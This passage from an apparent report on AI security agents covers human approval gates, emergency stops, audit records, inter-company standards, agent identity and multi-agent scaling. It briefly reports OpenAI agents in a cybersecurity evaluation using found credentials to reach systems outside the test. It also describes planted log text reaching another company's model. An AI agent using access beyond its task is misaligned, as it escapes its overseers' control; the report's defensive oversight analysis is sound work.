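Despite this warning, analysts who saw the verdicts missed 46% of the malicious emails labelled harmless, compared with 17% in the control group. Analysts who saw the verdicts wrongly flagged 54% of the harmless emails labelled malicious, and the control group 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each analyst saw only one planted error of each kind, so these percentages are imprecise, but the 29-point difference in missed malicious emails is unlikely to be due to chance.

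Bono concludes that analysts do not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts, because they were no more likely than the control group to accept the false ones. That is a fair reading, but it should give little reassurance to a company that relies on approval to prevent mistaken containment. If analysts judged requests to isolate a server as they judged these emails, they would stop only 46% of the mistaken ones and refuse 12% of the justified ones. For the payment server at 30%, the gain from asking would fall from £59,000 to about £36,000, while the loss after a 6-minute wait would rise slightly to £30,000. Approval would then be barely worth the wait, although emails are not isolation requests and a server's owner may be more careful.

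With the agent, analysts in Bono's main scenario found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and 83% of the improvement came from not having to review emails the agent labelled harmless. He recommends that analysts never see those emails, since they mostly agree with the agent anyway. However, analysts still caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly labelled harmless, and they would catch none of these if the emails never reached them. It would be better to send analysts a random sample of the emails without the verdict, because the control group, which saw no verdicts, caught 83% of the attacks. Bono works for Microsoft, which has an interest in the agent's success.

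*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), a field study, gives a more favourable picture of routine work. The researchers spent 14 months in the SOC of a large university, where two of them worked as analysts. They built an agent that gathers evidence about an alert and drafts a report, but cannot change anything. Other analysts could use it during the last four months, and in more than 90% of cases they reused its output in the final report. The most frequent users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time, although this relies on analysts' own estimates of how long manual work takes.

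Banstola and colleagues found that ease of checking the agent's work affected adoption most. The agent presented evidence in the format that analysts already used, and later added screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Analysts also trusted it more as they adapted its instructions to their own habits. Greater trust is a benefit only if the agent is reliable, and a reuse rate of 90% could result from either careful checking or automation bias.

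### Making it easier to disagree

Explanations do not reliably protect against automation bias. According to *Trusting the Tool*, earlier studies found that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A paragraph explaining why the accountant's session looks malicious may therefore increase over-reliance if it is persuasive but hard to check. A link to the raw sign-in record is more useful because the manager can check it in seconds.

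Model-written summaries can also leave out what the approver needs. Banstola and colleagues cite a study by Kramer and others in which 18 analysts worked with summaries of 50 real incidents. Fully automatic summaries often omitted critical details or contained errors, while summaries that analysts wrote with the model reduced effort and were more consistent.

Another way to reduce over-reliance is to have people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. However, *ContextBuddy* (2025), which describes an AI assistant for investigating alerts, warns that delaying the recommendation may lead experienced analysts to trust the AI too little. Its assistant instead presents evidence for and against each type of intrusion and recommends none of them. This seems the better compromise for urgent requests, because an approver who must first form an independent view will take longer than 3 minutes,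 and the queue will grow.

The effort needed to refuse an action also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. The participants were not security analysts, but the result suggests that an approval screen encourages approval if approving takes one click and refusing requires a written reason.

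There is much less evidence on approval fatigue, the decline in attention after many similar requests. The analysts in Bono's study judged only 25 emails, too few to show what happens after several hundred. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) links high alert volumes to fatigue and worse decisions, but notes that few studies have measured how the way an AI's confidence is displayed affects whether analysts escalate.

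A company can test whether its analysts check requests before approving them by occasionally inserting one it knows to be wrong and counting how many analysts approve it. The gate should block this request even if an analyst approves it. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) instead counted how many times analysts changed their first judgement after reading an explanation. If analysts approve most requests within a few seconds, the company should shorten the queue or stop describing the step as human approval.

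### When nobody can be reached

AICARA's remote controller can be a person or an automated command node, and Kott and colleagues would let it both direct the agent and update the agent's software. When jamming or radio silence cuts the link, the command centre can no longer approve or veto the agent's actions or supervise it live. The only controls left are the limits set before the mission and the review after it.

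The commander therefore has to delegate authority in advance. For example, the orders might let the agent remove malware from the radio at any time and restart the navigation computer only when the vehicle is parked, but forbid it from ever shutting down a weapon during combat. Each permission should expire at the end of the mission.

If an agent stops whenever it loses contact, an attacker can disable it by jamming the radio, which is the same weakness as in an agent that stops when the gate is down. But if the agent gains wider powers when it loses contact, an attacker can jam the radio and then provoke it into shutting down something important. ASD's ACSC recommends that, besides stopping and escalating, agents keep some functions working when others fail. For a defensive agent, this could mean continuing to monitor, record and take low-impact actions, while anything that normally needs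 approval stays forbidden unless the commander has explicitly delegated it.

This rule is too strict for some military cases, where people may die if the agent does nothing. It works better in an office, where the usual problem is that a manager does not answer the phone. If there is a list of deputies to call, one of them will often be able to make the decision within minutes.

Kott writes that, in exceptional cases, safety may require an agent to contact a remote controller, enter a fail-safe mode or destroy itself. Self-destruction should be a last resort, since an attacker who learns what triggers it can get rid of the agent without finding it.

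The agent and the remote centre also need a procedure for when they regain contact. Kott warns that they could interfere with each other if they act at the same time. For instance, the centre might restart a computer while the agent is restoring it. The agent should first report every action still in force and every order still running, and the centre should then explicitly take over each one.

### Stopping the agent

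The NCSC advised in August that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Turner reports that this may require restricting the agent's network access and cutting its connection to the model, as well as ending the AI process. The means of stopping the agent also has to be outside the agent, as Summer Yue's experience with her inbox showed.

In an architecture with a permission gate, an emergency stop could have five steps:

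1. The gate refuses all new requests and cancels those still waiting.
2. It withdraws credentials already issued, which would otherwise remain valid for up to five minutes.
3. The network blocks the agent's connections to other systems and to the model.
4. Staff copy the agent's memory and logs before restarting anything.
5. A person decides which of the agent's earlier actions to reverse.

The last step is necessary because stopping an agent does not undo what it has done. If the agent has isolated 30 laptops, reconnecting them all automatically might let an intruder back into the network, while leaving them isolated stops 30 people from working.

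An intruder may try to use the emergency stop to disable the agent. The company could let any authorised member of the SOC stop the agent alone but require two people to restart it, and alert both of them whenever anyone uses the control. A few fixed playbooks could keep running while the agent is stopped so that the company still has some automated containment, provided they do not depend on the component that failed.

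Staff should practise stopping a live agent and time each step, because the gate's caps have to limit the damage until the stop is complete.

### Audit records and named responsibility

A reviewer cannot reconstruct an agent's decision by running it again. ASD's ACSC notes that agents may act differently even when their prompts appear identical, because model output varies and the surroundings change. The record therefore has to contain everything that influenced the decision at the time:

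- the telemetry that the agent read and the searches that failed
- the version of the model, its instructions and the limits in force
- the request, the gate's decision and the rule behind it
- what the approver saw, who answered and how long it took
- the command that ran, its measured effect and any reversal

The NCSC wants organisations to keep agents' transcripts together with access logs and network traffic, and to be able to analyse these records in near real time and later. Comparing transcripts with the other records is important because a transcript contains only what the model wrote about its actions. If the transcript mentions isolating one machine but the network log shows that two were isolated, someone may have stolen the agent's credentials.

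Full transcripts are long and repetitive, and ASD's ACSC warns that their size can make useful information hard to find. A short record for each decision, with links to the full material, would help reviewers.

The NCSC also advises making logs immutable where possible. One method is to store each record with a fingerprint calculated from that record and the previous fingerprint. Changing an old record then changes the fingerprints calculated for it and every later record, which reveals the change if a separate system holds a copy of the latest fingerprint. This method can't detect a record that was false when the agent's computer first sent it, so the gate and the network equipment should write their own records.

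Even with good records, someone must be responsible when a system makes a wrong decision. *Human in the loop*, from the UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), gives this accountability as the main reason for keeping people involved in military AI. ASD's ACSC says responsibility becomes harder to assign when several agents plan, retrieve data and act in turn, because no single component or person made the whole decision.

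Under the August advice, named individuals or groups should be responsible for an agent's activity. For an approved isolation, the obvious choice is the duty manager, unless that manager gets 20 requests an hour and sees only the agent's summary. Naming the manager as the approver would then be unfair and do little for safety, so responsibility should rest with whoever designed the approval process and decided how many people would staff it.

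### Does the EU's oversight rule apply?

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but this duty probably does not cover most defensive agents. Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it safely.

Whether an agent counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act depends mainly on its intended use. One high-risk category covers AI used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. Examples of safety components include fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres and systems that monitor water pressure. Recital 55 excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, so an agent intended only to protect a water company's computers from attack would not fall into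 this category.

Much depends on the word "solely" in recital 55. If the water company's agent also closes valves when the pressure is abnormal, it has a second purpose and may be high-risk. An agent that monitors employees for signs of data theft could fall under a different category, employment, if the company also uses it to evaluate their performance. Recitals guide how the Act is interpreted but are not binding, so a company with a borderline agent cannot rely on recital 55 alone.

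The Act more clearly excludes the agent on AICARA's vehicle, because it does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Any duty to keep a person in control of that agent therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as national defence policy. In the UK, LASR points to Joint Service Publication 936, the Ministry of Defence's guidelines for developing AI.

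## Interoperability between agents, tools and organisations

Companies have a good reason to connect their agents, even though a company cannot stop an agent that belongs to another. Attackers often use the same internet domain against several victims, so a warning from the first victim could protect the others within seconds. The agent that receives the warning has to read it, check who sent it and decide how to respond. Published standards specify most of the warning's format, but they cover the sender's identity less completely and leave the decision to the receiver.

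### Seven kinds of agreement

Agents, tools and organisations need to agree on at least seven things, from the names of log fields to the limits of delegated authority. OASIS, an industry standards body, publishes STIX, TAXII, OpenC2 and CACAO, four of the standards in the table. The group that writes an OASIS committee specification approves it, and the wider membership must also vote for it before it becomes an OASIS Standard.

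| Subject | Standard | What it defines | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event data | OCSF (Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework) | Common fields for security logs | Open project, launched in 2022 |
| Threat information | STIX and TAXII | STIX: records of threats, such as malicious domains. TAXII: how servers share those records | Version 2.1 of both became OASIS Standards in 2021 |
| Commands | OpenC2 | Short orders to security tools | OASIS committee specification since 2019 |
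| Shared playbooks | CACAO | Response steps that different products can run | Version 2.0 became a committee specification in 2023 |
| Access to tools | MCP (Model Context Protocol) | How an AI system finds and uses tools and data | In wide use, still changing |
| Messages between agents | A2A (Agent2Agent) | How agents describe their abilities and exchange tasks | Version 1.0 is out, still changing |
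| Identity and authority | OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE | Proof of who is asking and what they may do | Established for people and ordinary software, incomplete for chains of agents |

An OpenC2 command consists of an action, a target and optional details such as a duration, and a CACAO playbook can include such a command as one of its steps. Neither OpenC2 nor CACAO needs an AI model, and both suit the part of an agent that carries out decisions, where flexibility is a risk.

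MCP and A2A are newer protocols, created by Anthropic and Google respectively. According to InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations*, both companies transferred their protocols to the Linux Foundation in 2025, so neither protocol depends on one vendor. In TM Forum's *How telcos are building safe environments for AI agents*, Lester Thomas of Vodafone said that MCP is "almost a de facto standard" and that Vodafone has it in production, but warned that it introduces security risks. Vodafone was still developing a multi-agent design with A2A.

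Forrester's *MCP Doesn't Stand For "Many Critical Problems"* reports that some security staff mistake the two protocols for a policy engine. The protocols only carry requests, so a company that adopts both still needs a permission gate.

### One malicious domain, two companies

Suppose company A's agent finds that the accountant's laptop sent the stolen customer records to the domain payroll-sync.example. Company A shares threat information with company B, a haulage firm. The table shows the warning's path from A's laptop to B's reply.

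| Message | Content | How the receiver checks the sender | Authority it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A's laptop to A's agent (OCSF) | Time, laptop, user, domain, volume of data sent | Key held by the laptop's endpoint tool | To report events |
| 2. A's agent to B, through a shared server (STIX over TAXII) | The domain, the label "malicious activity", confidence 80 out of 100, valid for 30 days, A as author | The server checks A's credentials, and B checks the server's certificate | None |
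| 3. A's agent to B's agent (A2A) | "Assess this domain", a reference to the STIX record, a task number | Signed token that names A's agent, is valid only at B and soon expires | To submit a report and get a reply |
| 4. B's agent to B's log store (MCP) | "Which computers contacted this domain in the last 90 days?" | The agent's identity in B's own registry | To search these logs for this case |
| 5. B's gate to B's domain filter (OpenC2) | Action: deny. Target: the domain. Duration: 24 hours | Credential that the gate issues for this one action | To block one domain for a day |
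| 6. B's agent to A's agent (A2A) | "Completed", and whether B has seen the domain | Signed token from B | None |

Organisation A cannot directly block anything at organisation B, because B's filter accepts commands only from B's gate. If B let A's agent order blocks itself, an attacker who hijacked that agent could cut B off from its bank.

The gate applies B's own rule for blocking domains, and the outcome depends on the log search in message 4. If no computer at B has used the domain in 90 days, the gate blocks it without human approval. But the domain might belong to a file-transfer service through which customers send delivery orders, and 14 of B's computers might use it every week. In that case, the gate escalates the request to a person and sends message 5 only if that person agrees.

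A and B can reach opposite decisions from the same record and both be right. Suppose that blocking the domain would cost either company £50,000 in lost business, and that a successful theft, which the block could prevent, would cost either £400,000. A's agent is 80% sure that a thief is using the domain against A, so blocking it prevents an average loss of £320,000. If A's agent is right, there is perhaps a 5% chance that the thief will also attack B through the domain. The probability for B is therefore 0.8 × 0.05 = 4%, and blocking prevents an average loss of only £16,000. A should block the domain, but B should do so only if it finds more evidence, or if it doesn't use the domain and would lose almost nothing by blocking it.

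A genuine warning can also carry an attack. STIX records may include a free-text description, and if A's agent copies part of a log into it, any text an intruder planted in that part of the log will reach the model at B. B should therefore pass only checked fields, such as the domain and the dates, to the component that chooses a response.

Replies can contain just as little information. Pipeline's *Enabling Multi-Vendor Autonomous Assurance with Agentic AI* describes a telecoms system that uses A2A to ask outside vendors' agents to analyse problems in the vendors' own environments. The companies exchange only structured results and keep control of their data. Similarly, B can tell A that it has seen the domain without revealing which of B's computers use it.

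### What a shared format leaves open

Both companies can fill in every field correctly and still misunderstand each other. A's "confidence 80" is a judgement about the domain. If B's agent read it as the probability that B was under attack, it would value the block at £320,000 and cut off B's customers. "Completed" can be misread too. In A2A it means that B's agent has finished its task of assessing the domain, but A's agent might conclude that B has blocked the domain. The companies need written definitions of such fields, with examples to test their agents on.

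Trust is harder to standardise because organisations copy each other's warnings. Suppose company B thinks there is a 1% chance that a domain is malicious, and a warning from a reliable partner multiplies the odds by 10. One warning from company A raises the probability to about 9%, and a second, independent warning raises it to about 50%. If a third company republished A's warning under its own name, the copy adds no evidence and the probability stays at about 9%. An agent that requires two sources before acting therefore needs to trace each warning back to the original observation.

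The companies may also disagree about when to block the domain. A's investigators might prefer to leave it open for another day while they watch the intruder, whereas B wants to block it at once. If B blocks it, the intruder may notice and move to a new domain. STIX records can carry markings that limit who may see them, but these don't settle whether B should delay its own defence to help A's investigation.

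NATO faces the same difficulty between countries. Kott and colleagues argue that agents developed or bought by different nations are far more likely to work together if they share a reference architecture. AICARA's component for collaboration and negotiation has separate services for finding other agents, authenticating them, learning what services and capacity they offer, and planning with them. But Release 2.0 does not choose a message format, so two countries could both follow the architecture and still build agents that cannot exchange messages.

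A2A now fills part of this gap. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a short file that lists its abilities and the sign-in methods it accepts. An impostor can also publish a card, so A has to verify that B's card comes from B, for example by checking its signature against a key the companies exchanged when they began sharing information.

Joint planning is much less developed. A CACAO playbook could record that company A watches the intruder until noon and company B blocks the domain afterwards, but someone first has to negotiate that plan and decide what happens if one side breaks it. Cyber Shield will face the same problem, since its agents will have to identify, trust and communicate with each other under separate owners, according to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*. Until there is a better answer, a sensible joint plan would give each company a part that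 still makes sense if the other does nothing.

### Identity, impersonation and delegation

The simplest way to impersonate A's agent is to steal its token. Many systems use bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that such tokens are often stored unprotected in configuration files and logs. An attacker who copied one could report false domains to B in A's name.

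Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an extension to OAuth, makes a stolen token much less useful. One organisation's agent signs each request with a private key that never leaves its computer, and the other organisation rejects any request without a valid signature. Short-lived credentials also help. NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens in September.

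Even perfect authentication does not show that an agent is doing what its owner wants. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation found working credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An authentication check would have accepted these credentials as genuine. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, the agents shared access information with each other and got into systems and data outside the test.

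John Fiske of the Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, also warns of "identity drift", in which an agent gains new abilities while others' trust in it stays the same. For example, B may have approved A's agent when it could only write reports, and not know that A has since replaced its model. A sharing agreement could require each company to announce such changes, and B could suspend A's access while repeating its checks.

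Delegation complicates matters further, because one agent may ask another to act for it. The authority that reaches the last agent should be no more than

rights of the person ∩ rights of each agent in the chain ∩ rights the task needs

where ∩ means the rights that all of them have in common. Suppose an analyst at B may read all logs and disable accounts, and B's agent may read all logs and block domains. The agent asks a specialist agent at an outside supplier to check which computers looked up the suspicious domain. The specialist should receive permission to read those lookup records and nothing else. If B's agent simply passed on its own token, the supplier's agent could also block domains, and B's logs would attribute the block to B's agent.

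The token therefore has to identify both the agent and the party it acts for. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development that is meant to carry this information along a chain of people and agents and reduce the authority at each step. Another specification, WIMSE, concerns the identity of software that works across several systems. Existing standards can already supply narrow, temporary tokens, but they offer companies less support when a task passes through several agents with different owners.

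NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., February 2026) proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. It lists security agents that recommend or take action as one possible use case, with higher risk because security data is sensitive. The first phase covers agents inside an enterprise and excludes external agents from untrusted sources. It could therefore help an organisation manage its own agents, but would not help it decide how to treat agents from organisations it doesn't know.

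The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In reply to a separate NIST request for information about securing AI agents, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops OpenID Connect, described a mismatch between the detailed answers agents expect from identity systems and what organisations have installed. The US intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that federal agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

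On 27 October, NIST followed the proposal with ten principles, set out in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) and summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal access that its owner can revoke. It should also leave records it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet all ten.

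A practical guide is to follow, but Galluzzo's outline of a November talk still refers to a planned demonstration project. The FedScoop opinion article *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* says the demonstration will take place in a software-development setting. That would test identity and delegation, but not the pressure to act within minutes on another company's warning.

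### A2A and MCP in a 5G core

InfoQ describes a security system that uses both protocols in a large telecoms operator's 5G core, the part of a mobile network that authenticates phones and routes their traffic. *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI* (2026), an article from the open-source cloud software foundation CNCF, appears to describe the same system. Its author, Willem Berroubache, is a security architect at the telecoms group Orange.

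A statistical detector first scores the telemetry and passes on only unusual samples, which keeps down the cost of running language models. Five agents then share the work:

- The triage agent classifies the event and judges whether the pattern is new.
- The context agent uses MCP to collect information about the equipment involved.
- The detection-engineering agent writes a rule to catch the pattern in future, together with test data.
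- The response agent proposes a containment action.
- The reviewer agent approves, rejects or escalates each proposal.

The agents exchange tasks over A2A. In a sample message, the triage agent requests a new detection rule within 90 seconds. The message contains a trace number and references to the relevant data. The recipient fetches the data over MCP using its own identity, so the MCP server can control what that agent may read. Berroubache writes that his team used a trace number to reconstruct one automated decision in about 15 minutes, and estimates that it would otherwise have taken a day.

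References work well here because all five agents have the same owner. Company B could not follow a reference into Company A's inventory unless A gave it access. The operator has also kept its message schemas internal, which the InfoQ article describes as regrettable. The deployment is therefore evidence that A2A and MCP can connect agents within one company, but little evidence that they can connect agents from different companies.

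The sample message limits the new rule's "false-positive rate" to 0.005 but does not say which of the term's two meanings applies, so agents from different companies could both accept the message as valid and interpret the limit differently. If the limit is 0.5% of harmless events, a network with 10 million events a day could have up to 50,000 false alerts a day. If it is 0.5% of alerts, a rule that raised 99 real alerts would exceed the limit with one false alert.

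The reviewer decides by applying rules written as code, so it works much like a permission gate. In the sample policy, a containment action can run automatically if it affects no more than 0.2% of customer traffic, is reversible, has a confidence of at least 0.9 and does not involve equipment on a sensitive list. A second tool separately checks changes to the computing platform and can block them even after the reviewer has approved them.

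In the InfoQ article, the response agent estimates the affected traffic and the confidence, but a permission gate should take such facts from the operator's own records. The sample policy also contradicts the text, because the code automatically rejects a proposal with too large a blast radius, while the text sends it to a person. The author admits to underestimating the work of writing useful rules, and would now add a separate auditor to check whether each action had the expected effect.

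The article claims that the system cut average detection and response times by about 40% each. It also credits the agents with more than 80 new detection rules and says that the human work per rule fell from three hours to 15 minutes. These figures compare the system with the operator's previous one and come from the operator's own benchmark and incident records, not an independent study.

The article omits several facts needed to interpret the 40%. It gives no starting times, and a fall from 10 minutes to 6 minutes would matter far more against a 29-minute breakout than a fall from 10 hours to 6 hours. It also does not give the number of incidents, so a few unusually slow cases in the old system could account for much of the improvement. Average detection time excludes undetected intrusions. The article also does not report how many containment actions were wrong or how many false alerts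 the new rules raised, which matters because a system can easily respond faster by acting on weaker evidence.

Even if the 40% figure is accurate, the protocols may have contributed little to it. The operator introduced them together with the statistical detector, the language models and the reviewer, and the InfoQ article does not separate their effects. The IETF draft *Applicability of A2A to the Network Management* (2026) lists high-risk operations, timeliness and the reliability of collaboration as key challenges for A2A. InfoQ reports that the agents handle a case in a few seconds, which is encouraging on timeliness, but it gives no rate of failed or misunderstood messages.

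The two accounts also differ on how far the project has got. InfoQ calls it a "current production pattern with measured outcomes". In June 2026, Berroubache described a system in active development, with a rollout under way and the goal of faster detection and response. Both could be true if parts of the system were already running, but then the 40% may apply only to those parts. The InfoQ article argues that the most important measure is the time between a new kind of threat appearing and a working detection for it, but gives no figure for this.

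## Scaling from one agent to thousands

The telecoms operator's five agents form only ten pairs, so each can easily exchange tasks with all the others. A company with an agent on each of 1,000 computers has to decide which agents communicate, which ones settle disagreements and how much computing it can afford.

### Central, hierarchical and peer-to-peer arrangements

In a central arrangement, every agent reports to one coordinator, which makes the decisions. In a hierarchy, the agents form groups, and each group has a leader that handles local matters and consults the other leaders about the rest. Peer-to-peer agents communicate directly and decide together.

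In a peer-to-peer network that links every pair of n agents, there are n(n − 1)/2 links, or 499,500 for 1,000 agents. A central coordinator needs only 1,000, one to each agent. A hierarchy could divide the agents into 20 groups of 50, each with a leader, and link every pair of agents within a group and every pair of leaders. Each group would have 50 × 49/2 = 1,225 links, for 24,500 across all groups, and the links between leaders would add 190, for a total of 24,690. With 10,000 agents in groups of the same size, the hierarchy would have about 11 times as many links and the peer-to-peer network about 100 times as many.

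Having few links concentrates the traffic. Suppose the coordinator can handle 20 messages a second, and each of the 1,000 agents sends one a minute, or about 17 a second in total. By the queue formula for approval requests, a message takes an average of 0.3 seconds. If an attack doubles the traffic, messages arrive faster than the coordinator can handle them, and after ten minutes it is almost seven minutes behind. An equally fast group leader would receive fewer than two messages a second, so the attack would barely slow it.

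A central coordinator is also a single point of failure. Kott and colleagues suggest that its client agents could be full copies of it, ready to take over. This helps if the coordinator's computer fails, but a copy has the same software faults as the original.

Hierarchies can be fragile too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests in which researchers introduced faults into messages between agents. Teams without a hierarchy completed 53% of their tasks, compared with about 3% for hierarchies and for chains in which each agent passes work to the next. The flat teams did better because the evidence could reach its destination by another path. A hierarchy could gain some of this protection if each agent reported to two leaders. But shared channels also spread attacks. In another study the paper cites, malicious content in shared files reached 60–80% of the agents.

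A network split can defeat the gate's check that one payment server keeps working. If each side has one of the two servers, the agents on each side may isolate theirs on the assumption that the other will take over. A common remedy is to let only the side with more than half of the agents take actions that affect the whole company. If the split leaves 600 agents on one side and 400 on the other, the smaller side can still isolate workstations but not its payment server, even if an intruder is on it.

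*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a classical result in computer science that if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one agent may crash, no deterministic procedure can guarantee that the remaining agents will agree. This is because they can't tell a crashed agent from a slow one. Practical systems assume that messages will eventually arrive within some time limit, but an enemy can break that assumption by jamming the radio.

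| | Central | Hierarchical | Peer-to-peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links for 1,000 agents | 1,000 | 24,690 | 499,500 |
| Delay | Short until the coordinator falls behind | Short within a group, longer between groups | Short between neighbours, long for a joint decision |
| Single point of failure | The coordinator | Each leader, for its own group | None in the layout |
| Network split | Agents that lose the coordinator get no orders | Groups continue separately | Both sides continue and may contradict each other |
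| Supervision | One record and one place to stop the agents | One record and one stop for each group | Staff must collect records from, and send a stop order to, every agent |

For an office, a hierarchy with a central permission gate seems the best compromise. Groups can investigate on their own, while the gate counts isolations across the whole company. In case groups lose contact with the gate, it could divide its cap of 50 isolations in advance, giving each of the 20 groups two and keeping ten in reserve. A group that was cut off could then contain a small intrusion, and the groups together could never exceed the cap.

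### When extra agents help

Agents that work on separate incidents need little coordination, but putting several on the same incident is harder to justify. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement of agents, giving teams and single agents the same tools and computing budget. On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but results ranged from 80.8% better to 70% worse.

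Teams did best at financial analysis, where separate agents could study the news, read official filings and assess a company's operations. They did worst at a planning game in which a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. Teams had separate agents check the recipe and the inventory, although any agent could check both at once, and used much of their budget on messages.

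Investigating the accountant's sign-in is more like the financial task, because separate agents can search the identity, endpoint and network records at the same time. Containment is more like the planning game, because the decision to isolate the payment server depends on whether its backup is working. A single agent should take those steps in order.

Extra agents also helped less when a single agent already performed well. Once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, a team usually lost more through coordination than it gained. This result held up best when Kim and colleagues accounted for having only six benchmarks. None of the six tests cyber defence, although one includes some security tasks, so the threshold may be different for a SOC.

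Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked independently and 4.4-fold under a central coordinator. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause. The share of tasks that failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent, so a company should not expect 17 times as many wrong isolations.

The number of turns per task also grew faster than the number of agents. A single agent took about 7 turns, and extrapolating the trend gives 157 for a team of ten. Kim and colleagues conclude that, with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning once a team has more than three or four members.

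*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) attributes poor scaling to how agents are coordinated rather than how many there are. Its agents post findings to a shared store and search it instead of messaging each other. Each search returns a limited number of messages, so the amount each agent reads does not grow with the team, and findings remain available if the agent that posted them fails. The developers report that performance kept improving up to 128 agents. This is a promising design for sharing evidence about a large intrusion, but a company using it would need to protect and duplicate the store.

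Tests of agent teams have had mixed results. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) compared seven workflows on ten benchmarks, all with GPT-4.1, and found that teams improved some results and worsened others. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026) used agents to find the causes of failed tests, which is closer to a SOC's work. The single agent was about three times as fast as the team and cost half as much. Engineers preferred its report in one scenario and the team's in the other.

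Better instructions may help more than extra agents. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises a study of seven multi-agent systems that traced about 42% of failures to poor specification, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. Another 37% came from misunderstandings between agents. A company should therefore start with one agent per incident and add others only for searches that can run in parallel.

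### Conflicts, duplicated work and feedback loops

Agents can interfere with each other even if each acts sensibly. Suppose one agent is restoring the accountant's laptop over the network when another disconnects the laptop to isolate it. The restoration fails halfway and leaves the laptop unusable.

A lock can prevent this. Before an agent changes the laptop, it requests a lock from the gate, which then refuses changes from other agents. The lock should expire after, say, five minutes, because a crashed agent would otherwise keep it for ever. The gate also numbers each lock, and the laptop's endpoint tool rejects orders with an old number, so a slow agent cannot act after its lock has expired. Urgent containment needs a way to override a lock held for routine work.

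Locks can cause a deadlock. If one agent has locked the laptop and is waiting for the account, while another has locked the account and is waiting for the laptop, neither can proceed. To avoid this, all agents should request locks in the same order, for example accounts before computers. Locking the laptop also does not stop another agent from disabling the account that the restoration uses.

Duplicated work is less dangerous but wasteful. The stolen account may trigger separate alerts for the sign-in, the laptop and the file server, and three agents may each start an investigation. Kim and colleagues put the overlap between teammates' work at 41–50%, although they define overlap in two different ways. The remedy is to make one agent the owner of each incident. That agent receives new alerts about the same account or machines and can ask others for help. Ownership should expire if the owner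 stops responding, and the owner should be able to split an incident if the alerts prove unrelated.

A feedback loop starts when one agent's action produces telemetry that another agent treats as suspicious. Isolating a file server, for example, causes failed connections on every computer that uses it. If agents mistake those failures for an attack, they may isolate the computers too. Suppose each isolation triggers an average of r more. If r is below 1, one isolation eventually leads to 1/(1 − r) in total, so r = 0.8 gives five. If r is 2, there are more than 2,000 after ten rounds. The gate's cap would stop this, but it is better to keep r low by labelling telemetry caused by an agent's action.

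Errors can spread through messages in the same way. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one agent's mistake becomes the next agent's accepted input. It cites a study of a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed first plan was the best predictor of failure and the later agents corrected few earlier errors. Mixing models might reduce shared mistakes, but it can also lower performance. In a small test by Kim and colleagues, centrally coordinated teams with mixed models scored an average of 12.6 percentage points below teams that used only the stronger model.

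Agents may also follow the crowd. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had large groups of agents recommend unfamiliar songs. When the agents could see how many others had recommended each song, a few songs got far more recommendations than the rest, regardless of their appeal. The agents were generally far more susceptible to this than people, and less able to correct it. The effect may be weaker in a SOC, because a malicious domain leaves evidence and agents need not rely on taste. Still, agents should judge a domain before they see how many others have flagged it. The shared store that scaled to 128 agents ranks findings partly by how often other agents have cited them, which could encourage herding.

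Retries can turn a small fault into a flood of requests. If a tool, an agent and a coordinator each make up to four attempts, one failing request can become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Only one of them should retry, a limited number of times and with longer waits between attempts. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes an agent that works this way while searching security incidents for malicious activity that other tools missed. If the model's output is invalid, the system retries up to a limit and then discards the result. Discarding the result is sensible for an extra alert, but an agent that cannot complete a containment action should tell a person.

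### The cost of 10,000 investigations a day

Language model providers charge by the token, which is a fragment of text. If the company's agents carry out 10,000 investigations a day and each investigation uses 50,000 tokens, the total is 500 million tokens a day.

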